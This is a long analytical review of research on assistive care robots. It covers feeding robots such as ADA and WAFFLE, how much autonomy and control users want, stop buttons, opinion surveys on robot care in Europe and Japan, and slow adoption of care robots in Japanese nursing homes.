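After some meals with full autonomy, the participants tried low autonomy once and each of the three partly automatic modes twice. In one of the two trials of each partly automatic mode, the experimenters staged an error, and the robot recovered after one try. The timing error was a five-second delay after the mouth opened, and nobody noticed it. Participants said they would accept failed pick-ups about 30 percent of the time and bad deliveries about 25 percent of the time in return for more automation. Eight more people with mobility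 impairments watched the same modes on video, with an actor in the chair, and answered questions online.

Neither the laboratory participants nor the online participants showed a statistically significant preference for any level of autonomy. Laboratory participants said low autonomy took more effort than full autonomy. Automating one decision did not seem to reduce the effort, probably because they still had to attend to the screen for the other decisions. For daily use, they tended to favour low autonomy over the partly automatic modes. Online participants tended to feel that low autonomy gave them more control than partial autonomy with errors.

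This result does not show that users are indifferent. Suppose each of the ten had named a favourite between two modes. If all ten had chosen at random, eight or more would have agreed 11 percent of the time, so at least nine would have to agree to meet the usual 5 percent standard. Now suppose that three-quarters of all potential users prefer low autonomy. A sample of ten would include nine or ten of them only 24 percent of the time, so the count would miss that preference in about three studies out of four. Ratings carry more information than votes, so the real study probably had a better chance of detecting a preference, but ten people are still very few. To show indifference, the researchers would have had to state the smallest difference that matters to a user and collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

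Averages can also hide strong, opposing preferences. One man wanted to give a single command and leave everything except the speed to the robot. Another thought automation was better for most things, but wanted the robot to ask him what to do when it failed. The six participants with the most limited movement gave significantly higher ratings on the questions about autonomy than the other four.

The study's design also favoured low autonomy. The engineers assumed that people are experts at eating, so they tuned the robot to make any pick-up the user chose succeed. They staged errors only in the automatic modes, although real users sometimes choose badly too. Participants also based each judgement about daily use on one or two bites. The study is therefore better evidence about which errors people tolerate than about how much autonomy they want.

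### Out of the laboratory

Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues reported on a redesigned ADA in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (2025). They built it with Tyler Schrenk, who was paralysed by a spinal cord injury and for a long time would let only his mother feed him. He said that with a robot, "it would be me feeding me". He died in 2023, months before the robot was due in his home, and his friend Jonathan Ko, who is also paralysed, took his place. Both men are co-authors of the paper.

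Schrenk and the engineers listed what can go wrong at a meal. The user may cough, change their mind or get drawn into a conversation. The fork may miss, or the network may fail. Schrenk pointed out that users could solve many of these problems themselves if the robot let them, and the new design is based on that observation.

The user taps a piece of food in a live picture on their phone or tablet, and the software outlines three candidates for what they meant. Once they confirm one, the robot chooses among seven ways of skewering it, lifts it and waits. It approaches the mouth when told to, and waits again while the user eats. The system is human-in-the-loop by default, but users can let the robot skip these pauses. They can also pause the arm themselves, which brings up a list of options for what to do next, and they can switch to teleoperation at any time to move the arm directly. Users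 of the 2020 version could stop a movement but not restart it.

The user now also had an emergency stop button within reach. Near the face, the arm stopped at a force of one newton, roughly the weight of a small apple. A separate program checked 60 times a second that the force sensor and stop button were connected and that nobody had pressed the button. If the arm received no all-clear from this program for half a second, it stopped, so a loose cable would interrupt the meal rather than disable the button unnoticed.

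Five participants and Ko ate meals of their choice, including pizza, salmon and a sandwich, in an office, a conference room or a cafeteria. The robot picked up food successfully on 65 to 88 percent of attempts, depending on the person, and almost always delivered it where they could eat it. A typical bite took between one minute and nearly two and a half minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. Most participants still rated the robot above their caregivers for control and independence. Usability grades ranged from A+ to F, with the F coming from a man who already had a way of feeding himself.

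Users resolved 47 problems through the app, about two-thirds of the total, and the researchers stepped in 24 times to move a plate, straighten the fork or restart the software. One man, whose phone kept showing full-screen pop-ups, accounted for 22 of the 47. Without him, users resolved 25 problems and the researchers stepped in 21 times. The researchers had not shown participants how to teleoperate the arm or customise its positions, so the study tested the simpler controls.

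Ko had several problems when he used the robot at home for ten meals over five days. He spent alternate days in bed and in his wheelchair, which changed the angles between his face, the plate and the arm. His laptop and the joystick he works with his mouth left so little room that he compared the arm's movements to threading a needle. Reflections and backlight disrupted the face detection. The software once detected a shiny patch on his forehead as a face, which a caregiver fixed by putting a cap on him. A camera mount damaged in transit put the fork slightly off-centre, so food rolled away.

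When Ko did not trust the face detection, he steered the fork to his mouth himself. This took many separate movements, so he adjusted the arm's resting position between plate and mouth until turning a single joint would bring the fork to him. After that he needed only one button. When the robot could not find a path to the food, he moved the arm somewhere easier and let it try again, or let it get above the food and steered it the rest of the way himself. The robot delivered at least 80 percent of bites by itself in six of the ten meals, and picked up at least 80 percent by itself in five. An occupational therapist judged that Ko needed only supervision at meals with the robot, whereas he had been fully dependent before.

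Bainbridge's warning about sudden takeovers applies only weakly here. Unlike a plant operator facing an alarm, the user can take as long as he needs to think while the arm holds still, has been watching the fork all along, and practises at every meal. However, the evidence comes from one enthusiastic co-author, with researchers in the house to set up the robot, cut the food and monitor the software.

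Ko had hoped to work while eating, but couldn't because the robot needed his attention. One caregiver thought it limited his diet too much, and another said they had no time to set it up when he was in a hurry. Ko thought it reasonable for caregivers to feed him by hand if the robot took too long to prepare. These are practical problems rather than objections to being fed by a machine. The hardware also costs about $50,000, compared with $8,625 for Obi, a commercial feeding robot. Nanavati and colleagues found that of the many feeding robots sold in the past two decades, all but Obi and the Neater Eater had been discontinued, possibly because their fixed motions missed food, dropped it or strained the user's neck.

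### Sensing when to feed without being told

Giving a robot thirty commands during a meal is a burden. Ko and another participant gave commands by mouth joystick and voice, which they could not do while chewing or talking. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' participants preferred to speak to the robot when eating alone, but rated a screen higher when eating with others.

In *Control Without Control*, Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative called implicit control. The robot acts autonomously but adjusts to natural cues such as chewing, speech or facial expression, with no deliberate command from the user. They argue that people can feel in control of such a robot, based on their analysis of users' comments on two systems, WAFFLE and CRAFTT.

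WAFFLE decides when to bring a bite. The user wears glasses with a motion sensor and a microphone that rests on the throat and picks up vibrations from chewing, swallowing and speech. As Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues (2025), in *WAFFLE*, explain, they trained the software on 14 people without impairments eating with Obi. Twice a second it takes the latest second of data and predicts how many seconds remain until the next bite. It then compares this prediction, ŷ, with a threshold, τ:

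- if ŷ ≤ τ, the arm advances
- if ŷ > τ, the arm stops

When τ is 6 seconds, the robot moves the spoon forward if its prediction is 4 seconds. If the user then starts talking and the prediction rises to 8, the robot stops the spoon where it is. Raising τ makes the robot more assertive, and users can choose a setting from 1 to 5.

The predictions are poor. They were off by 2.8 seconds on average, while always guessing the average waiting time would have been off by 3.3 seconds. Among people who had controlled the arm themselves, the commands produced at the standard threshold matched its actual stops and starts 67 percent of the time. An arm that never moved would have matched about 60 percent of the time. Padmanabha and colleagues reasonably reply that many different timings are acceptable, so a mismatch is not necessarily a mistake. Frequent updates also help, because the robot can correct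 a wrong start half a second later.

Fifteen people without impairments tested WAFFLE while strapped into a wheelchair to limit their movement. Each person also tried a version that waited for an open mouth and one that delivered a bite every 45 seconds. Thirteen of the 15 ranked WAFFLE first overall. Two people with motor impairments then used it at home with a different robotic arm, but did not try the other two methods. A man with a spinal cord injury chose the least assertive setting and a woman with multiple sclerosis chose the most assertive, and both liked it. The woman said it was much better than her caregivers, who often watched television instead of her and offered food while she was still chewing.

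CRAFTT, developed at Imperial College London, adjusts how fast the robot's arm approaches and how far from the mouth it stops. A camera tracks small facial expressions, head movements and gaze, and the software estimates discomfort by comparing them with the same person's baseline. It then balances comfort against the time taken and the physical strain of reaching for the food. In a trial, 26 people without impairments compared CRAFTT with a version that did not adapt, without being told which was which. CRAFTT settled on different behaviour for different people, and one participant liked it because it was faster while another liked it because it was slower.

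### Feeling in control and being in control

Some good evidence supports Gupta and colleagues' claim. In the social meals, ratings for feeling in control averaged 5.1 out of 7 with both WAFFLE and the open-mouth method, and 3.3 with the 45-second timer. People evidently noticed whether the robot was responding to them, and this affected how in control they felt even when they gave no command.

The comments on CRAFTT are weaker evidence. They are answers to a question about which version participants would choose and why, not about control, and one person sorted them into themes. Gupta and colleagues report that 13 of 15 relevant comments described feeling in control, but they decided which comments were relevant, and the study had 26 participants. Some participants had also helped to build the systems. Across both studies, only two of the 43 participants had impairments.

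Padmanabha and colleagues asked the WAFFLE participants which methods made them feel in control, and published every answer. Seven of the 15 chose the open-mouth method, two chose WAFFLE, one chose the timer, and five did not single one out. Six of the seven who chose the open-mouth method still preferred WAFFLE overall. They gave up some control for a meal that took less effort and did not interrupt the conversation, whereas many of Gopinath's participants made the opposite trade with their robotic arm. Preferring a system is therefore not evidence that it makes someone feel in control.

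Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, whether users are actually in control depends on what the robot would do if they wanted something else. The four methods differ a good deal in how the robot would respond.

| Method | If the user does nothing | If the user changes their mind once the arm is moving |
|---|---|---|
| Open mouth | The arm waits | The arm keeps coming |
| WAFFLE | The arm advances | Chewing, talking or moving the head stops it |
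| Timer | The arm comes every 45 seconds | The arm keeps coming |
| CRAFTT | The arm comes | The arm may slow down or stop further away |

WAFFLE gives the user more control over stopping, while the open-mouth method gives more control over starting. This may be why their average ratings were equal even though individuals disagreed sharply. With WAFFLE, sitting quietly signals the robot to offer food, even if the person doesn't intend it to. One participant, who speaks slowly and pauses to think, felt the robot was smothering him with food. Another said he had to talk, chew or pretend to chew to refuse a bite. On the ten-level scale, WAFFLE behaves like level 6, where the machine acts unless the person objects in time, and the open-mouth method behaves like level 5.

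Users can also overestimate their control over the robot. One CRAFTT participant said, "I really felt I could stop it with my reactions." Gupta and colleagues write that a reaction can change the arm's speed and its final distance, but they describe none that reliably stops it. The belief did no harm in a laboratory, but someone who relied on it during a coughing fit might learn too late that it was wrong.

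A misreading matters more when the user cannot easily refuse the bite. If the robot offers melon five seconds early, most people can keep their mouths shut, and a general feeling of being in charge of the meal is probably enough. Someone who cannot turn their head and needs the fork placed inside their mouth has fewer ways to refuse. The man with the spinal cord injury who tested WAFFLE at home was such a user. In that study, the engineers had also made the arm finish its approach once it was within five centimetres of the mouth, because earlier participants had accidentally stopped it by opening their mouths in anticipation. The wearable sensors could no longer pause the arm over that last stretch.

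Gupta and colleagues found that errors weakened the feeling of control, and conclude that an implicit system needs some minimum reliability. They add that disabled users may still feel in control of a less reliable robot, since the alternative is a caregiver. They may well be right, but using that feeling as a measure calls for caution, because people with few alternatives may be satisfied with a machine that gives them little real control. One of Bhattacharjee's participants said the robot's limitations would not stop him using it, because it "beats going hungry".

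### What a stop button adds

In March 2026 the ADA team presented a version that feeds with a spoon. Keeping the spoon level ruled out many of the arm's usual paths, so the arm sometimes rose above the user's head or reached around the side of the wheelchair. In *Study in Spoons*, Rainbolt, Sathanur and colleagues showed videos of these movements to a man with quadriplegia who had used ADA before, and he said he "would have kill-switched immediately".

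Implicit control would have been little help to him. WAFFLE responds to signs that someone is busy eating or talking, and CRAFTT to signs of discomfort, but neither can be expected to detect every reason for wanting an arm to stop. A stop button works whatever the reason, and because it uses a separate channel, the person can still halt the robot when it has misread a face. A user who knows the button works may be more willing to leave routine decisions to the machine, though none of these studies tested that.

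The button has to suit the person. ADA uses a standard accessibility switch, which the researchers mount wherever the user can reach it. Someone who cannot press anything would need another signal that still works while they are coughing or have a full mouth. What the arm does after the press also matters, because a fork that freezes in front of someone's eyes is only slightly better than one that keeps moving. ADA's pause function handles this better than an emergency stop because it lets the user send the arm back or steer it away.

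Gupta and colleagues mention an explicit safety override only briefly, as something designers could add. One WAFFLE participant suggested a more thorough combination, in which an open mouth would start the arm and the wearable sensors would slow or stop it on the way. The robot would then need a clear request before bringing food, but any sign of chewing or talking would hold it back. If the robot missed the open mouth, the user would only have to wait a few seconds. The user would still have a separate stop button in case the sensors missed a later cue.

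## What surveys and experiments show about accepting care from a robot

In 2012, 60 percent of Europeans wanted a ban on robots that care for children, older people or disabled people, according to the European Union's regular opinion survey, Eurobarometer. In a Japanese survey, more than 80 percent said they would accept nursing care from a robot. Differences between the questions explain much of the gap.

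### How the question shapes the answer

Eurobarometer interviewed 26,751 people in person in 27 countries. Respondents could name at most two areas where they would ban robots. One option combined the care of children, older people and disabled people, so someone who objected only to robot babysitters would have chosen it. In another question, people rated how comfortable they would feel if a robot minded their children or elderly parents. Neither question was about the respondent's own care.

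The interviewers described a robot as an autonomous machine, such as a robot cleaner or a kind of factory co-worker. A robotic arm that moves only when its user pushes a joystick hardly fits that description. Few respondents could judge from experience, since 87 percent had never used a robot, according to Robohub's *Europeans attitudes towards robots 2012* (2012).

People distinguished between kinds of care. In the United Kingdom, 61 percent would have banned robots from looking after children, older people and disabled people, but only 30 percent from health care, according to Robohub's *What does the UK public think about robots?* Perhaps they pictured a robot left in charge of a vulnerable person and objected to that more than to a machine in a hospital.

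In the Japanese survey, the Tokyo care provider Orix Living asked people about their own care. Nippon.com's *Over 80% of Japanese Would Welcome Robot Caregivers* reports that 13.1 percent would like robots to care for them, 71.2 percent would agree if someone recommended it, and 14.7 percent were opposed. Nippon.com doesn't say how many people responded or how Orix Living found them, so they may not represent Japan as a whole.

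The headline figure therefore depends on a large middle group who have not asked for a robot but would accept one if advised to. The survey does not distinguish between people who would agree because a trusted nurse thinks a robot would help and people who have hardly any choice because the care home has nobody else to send.

About half (51.3 percent) gave as a reason that they liked not having to worry about a robot's welfare, and 27.2 percent said they felt more reserved around human carers, even though they thought humans gave better care. Some people evidently find it a strain to be looked after by another person, and a robot spares them that. Asked which robots they would want, 68 percent of men and 65 percent of women chose equipment that helps the body move, while far fewer (28 and 39 percent) chose a robot to talk to. Most seem to have wanted help with a movement, which is a much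 narrower task than looking after someone's parents.

### Surveys since 2012

Eurobarometer later changed its care question, and in 2014 and 2017 it asked how comfortable people felt about a robot that provided services and companionship to "elderly and infirm people", with no mention of children. In *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel (2019) analysed these surveys and the 2012 survey, which covered 80,396 people in all. On a scale from 0 (totally uncomfortable) to 9 (totally comfortable), the average answer to the care question was 3.44 in 2014 and 3.34 in 2017. Individual answers had a standard deviation of about 3, so the fall was roughly 0.03 standard deviations, below the 0.2 that they treat as a small effect. Comfort with a robot assistant at work fell much more, from 5.09 in 2012 to 4.17 in 2017.

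Europeans were uncomfortable with robot care, but it was not what they disliked most. In 2017 they gave robotic surgery 3.19 and travel in a driverless car 2.87. In all three cases someone's physical safety depends on a machine, and that may trouble people more than anything specific to care, though the surveys did not test this explanation.

Within Europe, differences between countries accounted for only 3 to 6 percent of the variation in how people rated the tasks, and the rest was among people in the same country.

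Reports in June 2026 of low support for robot carers drew on Hexagon's *People want robots in warehouses and factories not hospitals or schools* (2026). Hexagon, which sells measurement and automation technology, commissioned a survey of 9,000 adults and 9,000 children aged 8 to 18 in nine countries, including Japan, China, India and the United States. In October and November 2025, respondents said whether they would prefer a human or a robot for each of several tasks. For the care of sick people, older people or children, 71 percent of adults chose a human and 12 percent a robot, the lowest share for any task. For lifting and moving heavy items, 68 percent chose a robot.

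Asking people to choose between a human and a robot measures which they prefer, but people often accept options they don't prefer. Someone who would rather have a human carer may still take a robot over a long wait for help. The 12 percent who chose a robot are close to the 13.1 percent in Japan who said they would like robot care, so the two surveys may conflict less than their headlines suggest. If Hexagon had offered "a robot, if someone recommended it", many more people would probably have accepted one. Hexagon's survey also found that 45 percent of adults were comfortable with robots in hospitals and clinics.

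The technology ethicist Blay Whitby, quoted by Hexagon, says that most people reject care by a robot but welcome technology that helps them stay independent at home. He calls this "the same technology, just framed differently". He is probably only partly right, because the second description also changes who is in charge. A person who stays independent uses the machine instead of being cared for by it. To separate the effect of framing from the effect of control, a pollster would have to describe the same robot in both ways to randomly chosen halves of a sample, and also vary who controls it.

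Other answers suggest that control does matter to people. Only 14 percent of the adults in Hexagon's survey would want robots in charge, and 86 percent thought clear rules about what robots may do were essential. Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) found a similar pattern in attitudes to the workplace. Although 62 percent of Europeans viewed robots and AI at work positively, 74 percent supported a ban on fully automated decisions. The European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that a majority also supported using robots and AI to make decisions at work. The last two findings are compatible if people want a human to have the final say.

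The most detailed recent evidence from Japan is a survey by nurses and engineers at Chiba University and elsewhere, which asked older people, families and care staff whether they would like to use a home-care robot, both for themselves and for a relative. Chiba University's *Are We Ready for Robot Caregivers?* (2025) sums up the answer as a cautious "Yes, if...", depending on privacy, safety and trust. The survey covered 4,890 people, but the published results rest on about a quarter of them: 1,122 actual or potential users and 83 robot developers. If the others did not reply, the results may overrepresent people interested in robots. The university's announcement gives no overall percentage willing to use one.

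People under 65 were the most open to care from a robot, as were those who followed news about robots or wanted to test new ones. Women were slightly more positive than men, whereas in Europe men had the more favourable view. The openness of people under 65 is encouraging for manufacturers, but it is weak evidence of current demand because most of them will not need care for years.

Users' willingness to share data depended on who would receive it. About 80 percent would share data such as vital signs and voice recordings with health professionals for research, but only 40 to 50 percent would share them with robotics companies. A robot's maker might therefore meet less resistance if a hospital or university held the data. This is a guess, because the study did not offer anyone a choice between robots with strong and weak privacy protection. Users who supported robots also said privacy was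 important, but this does not show that better privacy would persuade those who did not support them.

### What older people fear and want

Surveys with fixed answers cannot reveal a worry that the pollster did not think of. For *Assistive Robotics for Healthy Aging*, Potter, Hawley and colleagues (2026) held workshops at three places in the United Kingdom with 20 people aged 55 to 96, along with some relatives and carers. In the first round, participants discussed the daily lives of fictional older people, which made it easier to talk about embarrassing difficulties. In the second, they discussed drawings of six imaginary robots, including EasyUp, which helped people move about and climb stairs, and Toilittle, which helped them use the toilet.

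Safety was the main concern. People wanted to know what would happen if a robot broke down while helping someone on the stairs. They also worried about who would see the data it collected, whether it would fit in their homes, and whether robot care would replace human care. Several worried about the work a robot would bring, such as charging, cleaning and remembering how to use it, and one participant objected that the robot was supposed to look after them.

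They asked two kinds of questions about control. Some, such as "Can you tell it to stop?", were about overriding the robot. Others were about who would decide how much exercise a robot such as Motibot, a motivational coach, should recommend. A user could silence Motibot every morning and still have no say in the programme it followed. People also wanted a robot to be able to explain what it was doing, and many expected to control it by voice.

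The workshops cannot show how common these worries are. Whenever a participant said they would accept a robot, the facilitators asked about control, safety and other set topics, so some of the concerns were prompted. All the older participants were White British, and none had dementia or severe frailty, although people with these conditions might depend on such robots most.

Older studies had similar results. Researchers at Penn State found that older people would welcome robots as helpers but feared them as masters. Beer and Takayama interviewed 12 older Americans in 2011 about a mobile robot for video calls, and found that they preferred controlling it themselves to relying on others. *What social and environmental considerations are important for socially assistive robotic adoption* (Nield, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) includes that interview study in its review, then reports a survey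 of older people in South Yorkshire about robots in their own homes.

Nield and colleagues' first questionnaire had 100 respondents, and their second, about home healthcare robots, had 46. The description covered a wide range of services, but respondents were to think mainly of robots that help with physical mobility and everyday tasks. Their average answers to most statements were close to neutral, and 47 percent were unsure whether they would use such a robot. Nobody in their social circle was encouraging them to get one. They worried about legal problems and mistakes the robot might make, and thought they would need a support service. The abstract says older adults are willing to use these robots if the function, cost, environmental impact and legal risk are right, which is more positive than the answers justify.

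The researchers then gave a price of £1,500 to £2,000, and 22 percent said they would buy the robot, 18 percent would rent it, and 56 percent would use it if it were free. The published figures don't show how many people would refuse a free robot, because it is unclear whether each person could give more than one answer. If each person gave only one, the three groups add up to 96 percent, so almost everyone would take the robot on some terms and the main obstacle is money. If people could give several, 44 percent would refuse the robot even if it were free, so a large minority has some other objection.

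The price was unrealistically low because it came from the TurtleBot4, a teaching robot that is built on the base of a robot vacuum cleaner and cannot help anyone out of a chair. The feeding robot ADA's hardware costs many times as much. The respondents were also mostly healthy and highly educated, and only 11 percent of those in the first survey considered themselves or someone they cared for frail.

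People who have used robots tend to view them more favourably. In a Eurobarometer survey covered by Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining*, 82 percent of people who had used a robot viewed robots positively, compared with 60 percent of those who had not. Of those who had used one, 29 percent said they would buy a robot, compared with 7 percent of those who had not. Using a robot may improve people's opinion, but people who already like robots are also more likely to buy one or take a job that involves one. Using a robot vacuum cleaner also does little to prepare someone for a robot that touches them. And survey respondents can express support without having to pay, retrain or make room for a robot at home. Japanese nursing homes have been slow to adopt care robots despite favourable surveys.

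### Who gives the robot its instructions

Unlike these surveys, *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) varied the amount of control a person would have. It used short written scenarios about Stretch, a wheeled household robot with one arm. The 21 participants, 18 of them women, were aged 18 to 34 and came from an American university. After watching a 90-second video of the robot at work, they read about four versions of it. The first was fully autonomous and could start chores on its own. The second learned chores from the user's demonstrations. A hired professional drove the third from a distance, and the user drove the fourth.

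For each version, participants answered six questions about control, predictability, responsibility and similar matters, on a scale from 1 to 5. Yang and colleagues averaged the answers into a score for sense of agency. They then fitted a statistical model, which in simplified form is

agency = 3.37 − 0.87 × A − 2.00 × T + 0.98 × A × T

A is 1 if the robot acts autonomously and 0 if someone drives it. T is 1 if a third party (the manufacturer or the hired operator) programs or drives it, and 0 if the user does. For the fully autonomous robot both are 1, so the prediction is 3.37 − 0.87 − 2.00 + 0.98 = 1.48.

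| Robot | Who determines what it does | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|---|
| Driven by the user | The user, movement by movement | 3.4 |
| Taught by the user | The robot, from the user's demonstrations | 2.5 |
| Fully autonomous | The robot, from the manufacturer's program | 1.5 |
| Driven by a professional | A hired operator | 1.4 |

Users felt no more agency with a human operator than with a fully autonomous machine, and the difference between the bottom two rows was not statistically significant. Participants seemed to care more about being in control themselves than about having a human in control. Trust made a large difference, adding 1.25 points. For someone who fully trusted the operator, the model's predicted score for the professionally operated robot is 2.6, about the same as for the one the user had taught.

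Yang and colleagues conclude that people can keep much of their sense of agency with an autonomous robot if they program it themselves, but the experiment does not quite isolate the effect of programming. Participants also read that they could take over the taught robot with a controller whenever its behaviour did not satisfy them. The description of the fully autonomous robot mentioned no controller, and only that robot could start a chore unasked. The taught robot's extra point could therefore have come from the teaching, the override, or the knowledge that it would not start by itself. Its score of 2.5 is still below the middle of the scale, so participants kept only part of the feeling of control.

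Participants also ranked the four robots for household jobs. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they mostly preferred the autonomous robot or the one they had taught. For feeding a dog or playing a board game with a sick mother while away, most wanted to drive the robot themselves, but they disagreed on the next best choice. Some wanted another human involved, while 43 percent ranked the taught robot above the hired operator. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching medicine after surgery, they overwhelmingly wanted to drive the robot themselves and ranked the autonomous one last.

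So people may accept autonomy for chores and refuse it where a mistake could hurt someone. This would explain the low support for robot carers in the opinion surveys better than a general dislike of robots would. But the preferences came from young people imagining the situation. Someone who has just had surgery may not want to steer a robot to the kitchen, and some participants doubted they could drive the robot well. When Gopinath and colleagues tested a real robotic arm, the injured participants came to want more help, unlike the uninjured ones. Yang and colleagues recommend repeating their study with disabled people. They cite earlier evidence that perceived control significantly affects whether physically disabled people intend to use a care robot.

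### How much control is enough

Feeling a sense of agency in an imagined home is quite different from making a decision with consequences. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) had people make such a decision in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, though about a forecasting program rather than a robot. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even when it makes fewer than the person would.

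In the first of three experiments, nearly 300 people predicted how well individual school students had done in a standardised mathematics test, and earned more money for better predictions. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model. The experimenters told everyone that the model was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. In the group that could use the model only if they left its forecasts unchanged, 32 percent chose it. In a group that could raise or lower each forecast by up to 10 points, 76 percent chose it, as did 73 percent of a group that could change only 10 of the 20 forecasts, but by any amount. Allowing people to make limited changes more than doubled the model's use, and people predicted better because more of them relied on it.

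In the second experiment, people were about as willing to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 2 points as when they could adjust them by up to 10. They wanted some control but cared little how much. In the third, people who had been able to adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose an algorithm again.

This is stronger evidence that control changes acceptance than the surveys provide, because the experimenters assigned the amount of control at random and the participants had money at stake. How far it applies to care is uncertain. A bad forecast costs a few cents and involves no physical contact. Participants could also inspect and correct each number before it counted, while a person already being lifted by a robot would not have that time.

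If the result does carry over, a manufacturer could win acceptance by giving users only a little control, for example by letting them adjust the speed of a feeding robot's spoon within a narrow range. This might well improve the meal. But people responded to a 2-point adjustment much as they did to a 10-point one, so willingness to use the robot would be weak evidence of how much control users have. They could be satisfied with the speed setting even if they had no way to refuse a bite.

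## Japanese nursing homes: subsidies, slow adoption and the work robots create

Most Japanese poll respondents said they would accept nursing care from a robot, and the government has long subsidised such machines. Yet in 2019 only about 10 percent of more than 9,000 care facilities had introduced any robot, according to Allison's review of *Robots Won't Save Japan*, a book by the anthropologist James Wright. By late 2025 nearly half of residential homes had sensors that monitor residents, but far fewer had machines for lifting or companionship.

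### What the government pays for

In 2024, 29.3 percent of Japan's population was 65 or older. Officials expect a shortage of 570,000 care workers by 2040 (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026, *Robots and labor in the service sector*). Care work paid an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, barely more than the minimum wage, and 14.3 percent of those who left it cited lower back pain.

Wright considers the shortage of care workers partly artificial and argues that higher wages would attract more people (Marshall, 2023, *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won’t Save Japan*). Tax rules also discourage many married women from working more than half-time. In 2017, only 213 foreigners passed the exam for certified care workers, compared with 65,000 Japanese.

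The government's 2015 Robot Strategy aimed to raise the share of people who want to use robots in providing care from 60 to 80 percent, and to protect workers' backs by having robots help with lifting. From 2013 the health and economy ministries chose tasks, such as lifting and communication, and subsidised companies that developed robots for them. From 2015 the central government also gave prefectures money for improving care, some of which they could use to help homes buy robots. In 2017 a prefecture typically paid half the price of each robot, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000), to the homes that applied first. Marshall notes that by 2018 the national government had spent more than $300 million, although the world market for care robots was worth only $48 million.

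Officially, a care robot must sense, decide and act physically, and must either help care workers directly or make a resident more independent. Eggleston and colleagues sort the health ministry's ten types into three groups:

- Transfer aids help staff move people, for example from a bed to a wheelchair. The worker wears some of them, and others are separate machines.
- Mobility robots help residents to walk, use the toilet or bathe.
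- Monitoring and communication robots include sensors that alert staff when someone gets out of bed or falls, and social robots that provide company.

A bed sensor fits this definition loosely, because it only sends an alert. More than half of the nursing homes that had a "robot" in 2017 had monitoring devices, so figures for robot adoption in Japan largely reflect the use of sensors.

### How many homes have robots

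Surveys disagree about adoption mainly because they cover different kinds of care provider and count different technologies.

| Survey | Who answered | Any care robot | Robots or other technology, including record software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 857 nursing homes | 26% | Not reported |
| 2019 | More than 9,000 care facilities | About 10% | Not reported |
| Fukuoka, late 2025 | 1,386 care providers of all kinds | 28% | 74% |
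| National, late 2025 | 4,502 care providers of all kinds | Not reported | 62% |
| National, late 2025 | 493 special nursing homes, included above | Not reported | 90% |

The 2017 figure of 26 percent covers only nursing homes, while the 2019 figure of 10 percent probably also includes day centres and agencies that send carers to people's houses, which have less use for a lifting machine. The drop therefore does not mean that nursing homes got rid of their robots.

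Fukuoka Prefecture's *介護ロボット・ＩＣＴの導入状況に関するアンケート調査結果*, a survey of providers in October and November 2025, found that care robots were much more common among larger providers. Among those with ten or fewer staff, 6 percent had a robot, compared with 71 percent of those with more than 50. Overall, 18.6 percent had fully introduced care robots, 8.9 percent had partly done so, 14.3 percent were considering it and 58.2 percent had not introduced any. Only 16.9 percent of the prefecture's providers replied, and those interested in technology may have been more likely to do so.

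The prefecture's highest figure, 73.8 percent, includes any provider with either robots or information technology. Of these 1,023 providers, 641 had no robots. Nearly every provider with information technology used care software, which includes electronic record-keeping.

The same applies to the 90 percent figure for special nursing homes, which provide long-term care and are the most popular type. It comes from the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業* (2026), a national survey of technology and working conditions in care. The 90 percent figure includes record-keeping software, staff intercoms and wearable devices that measure temperature or blood pressure. The survey's figures for individual devices are more informative. In the table, the adoption column covers 2,565 residential and overnight services, while the other two columns cover device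 owners of every kind.

| Device | Services that have it | Owners who no longer use it | Average price per unit (yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping and similar software | 56.4% | 0.3% | 4.7 million for the whole system |
| Monitoring sensors | 47.2% | 1.8% | 250,000 |
| Bathing aids | 26.2% | 2.7% | 3.3 million |
| Transfer aids | 15.8% | 18.7% | 570,000 |
| Mobility aids | 4.4% | 11.8% | 520,000 |
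| Communication robots | 2.9% | 18.8% | 390,000 |
| Toileting aids | 2.2% | 12.8% | 420,000 |

Monitoring sensors have spread quickly since fiscal 2022, when 30 percent of these services had them, and almost all buyers keep using them. Nearly one in five owners of transfer aids or communication robots has stopped using them. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *報告書（案）* (2026), the full report on the survey, records that the most common reason given for both was that the device had not had the expected effect. A researcher on Japanese care robots, writing in Asia Times (2026), still sees a big gap between staged demonstrations and everyday care.

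### Why homes do not buy

The ministry asked the 1,292 providers that had none of the listed technologies why they had not adopted any. The most common reasons were the purchase price (67.9 percent) and the running costs (48.8 percent), followed by the need to train staff and change how they work (36.1 percent), the difficulty of choosing a suitable device (32.1 percent) and the trouble of installing and maintaining it (30.0 percent). Only 8.0 percent said they were reluctant to use the technology.

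Equipping a nursing home can cost much more than the price of a single device, because every bed may need a sensor. The average owner has 30 sensors and spent 6.9 million yen on them. Subsidies evidently help, since 69 percent of providers that had installed technology since fiscal 2023 had applied for one.

But a larger subsidy would not persuade everyone. Among the providers with no technology, 870 had never applied for a subsidy. Half of those, or a third of all providers without technology, said there was nothing they wanted to install. Another 22.5 percent of the 870 did not know about the subsidies, a problem that would be much easier to fix.

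The low figure for reluctance also calls for some caution, because each provider returned one questionnaire, probably filled in by a manager, and managers do not do most of the lifting. A care worker who dislikes a robot may influence the decision about adopting it without appearing in the statistics. Finding out how that happens requires observing a home as it tries a robot.

### Seven months at Sakura

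During fieldwork between 2016 and 2020, Wright spent seven months at a nursing home in Kanagawa Prefecture that he calls Sakura. He watched how staff worked before the robots came, then followed six-week trials of three robots. The home had 37 care staff and 80 residents. The residents' average age was 89, and more than half of them used wheelchairs. Wright had also spent three months with engineers at the national research institute that ran the government's main care-robot project.

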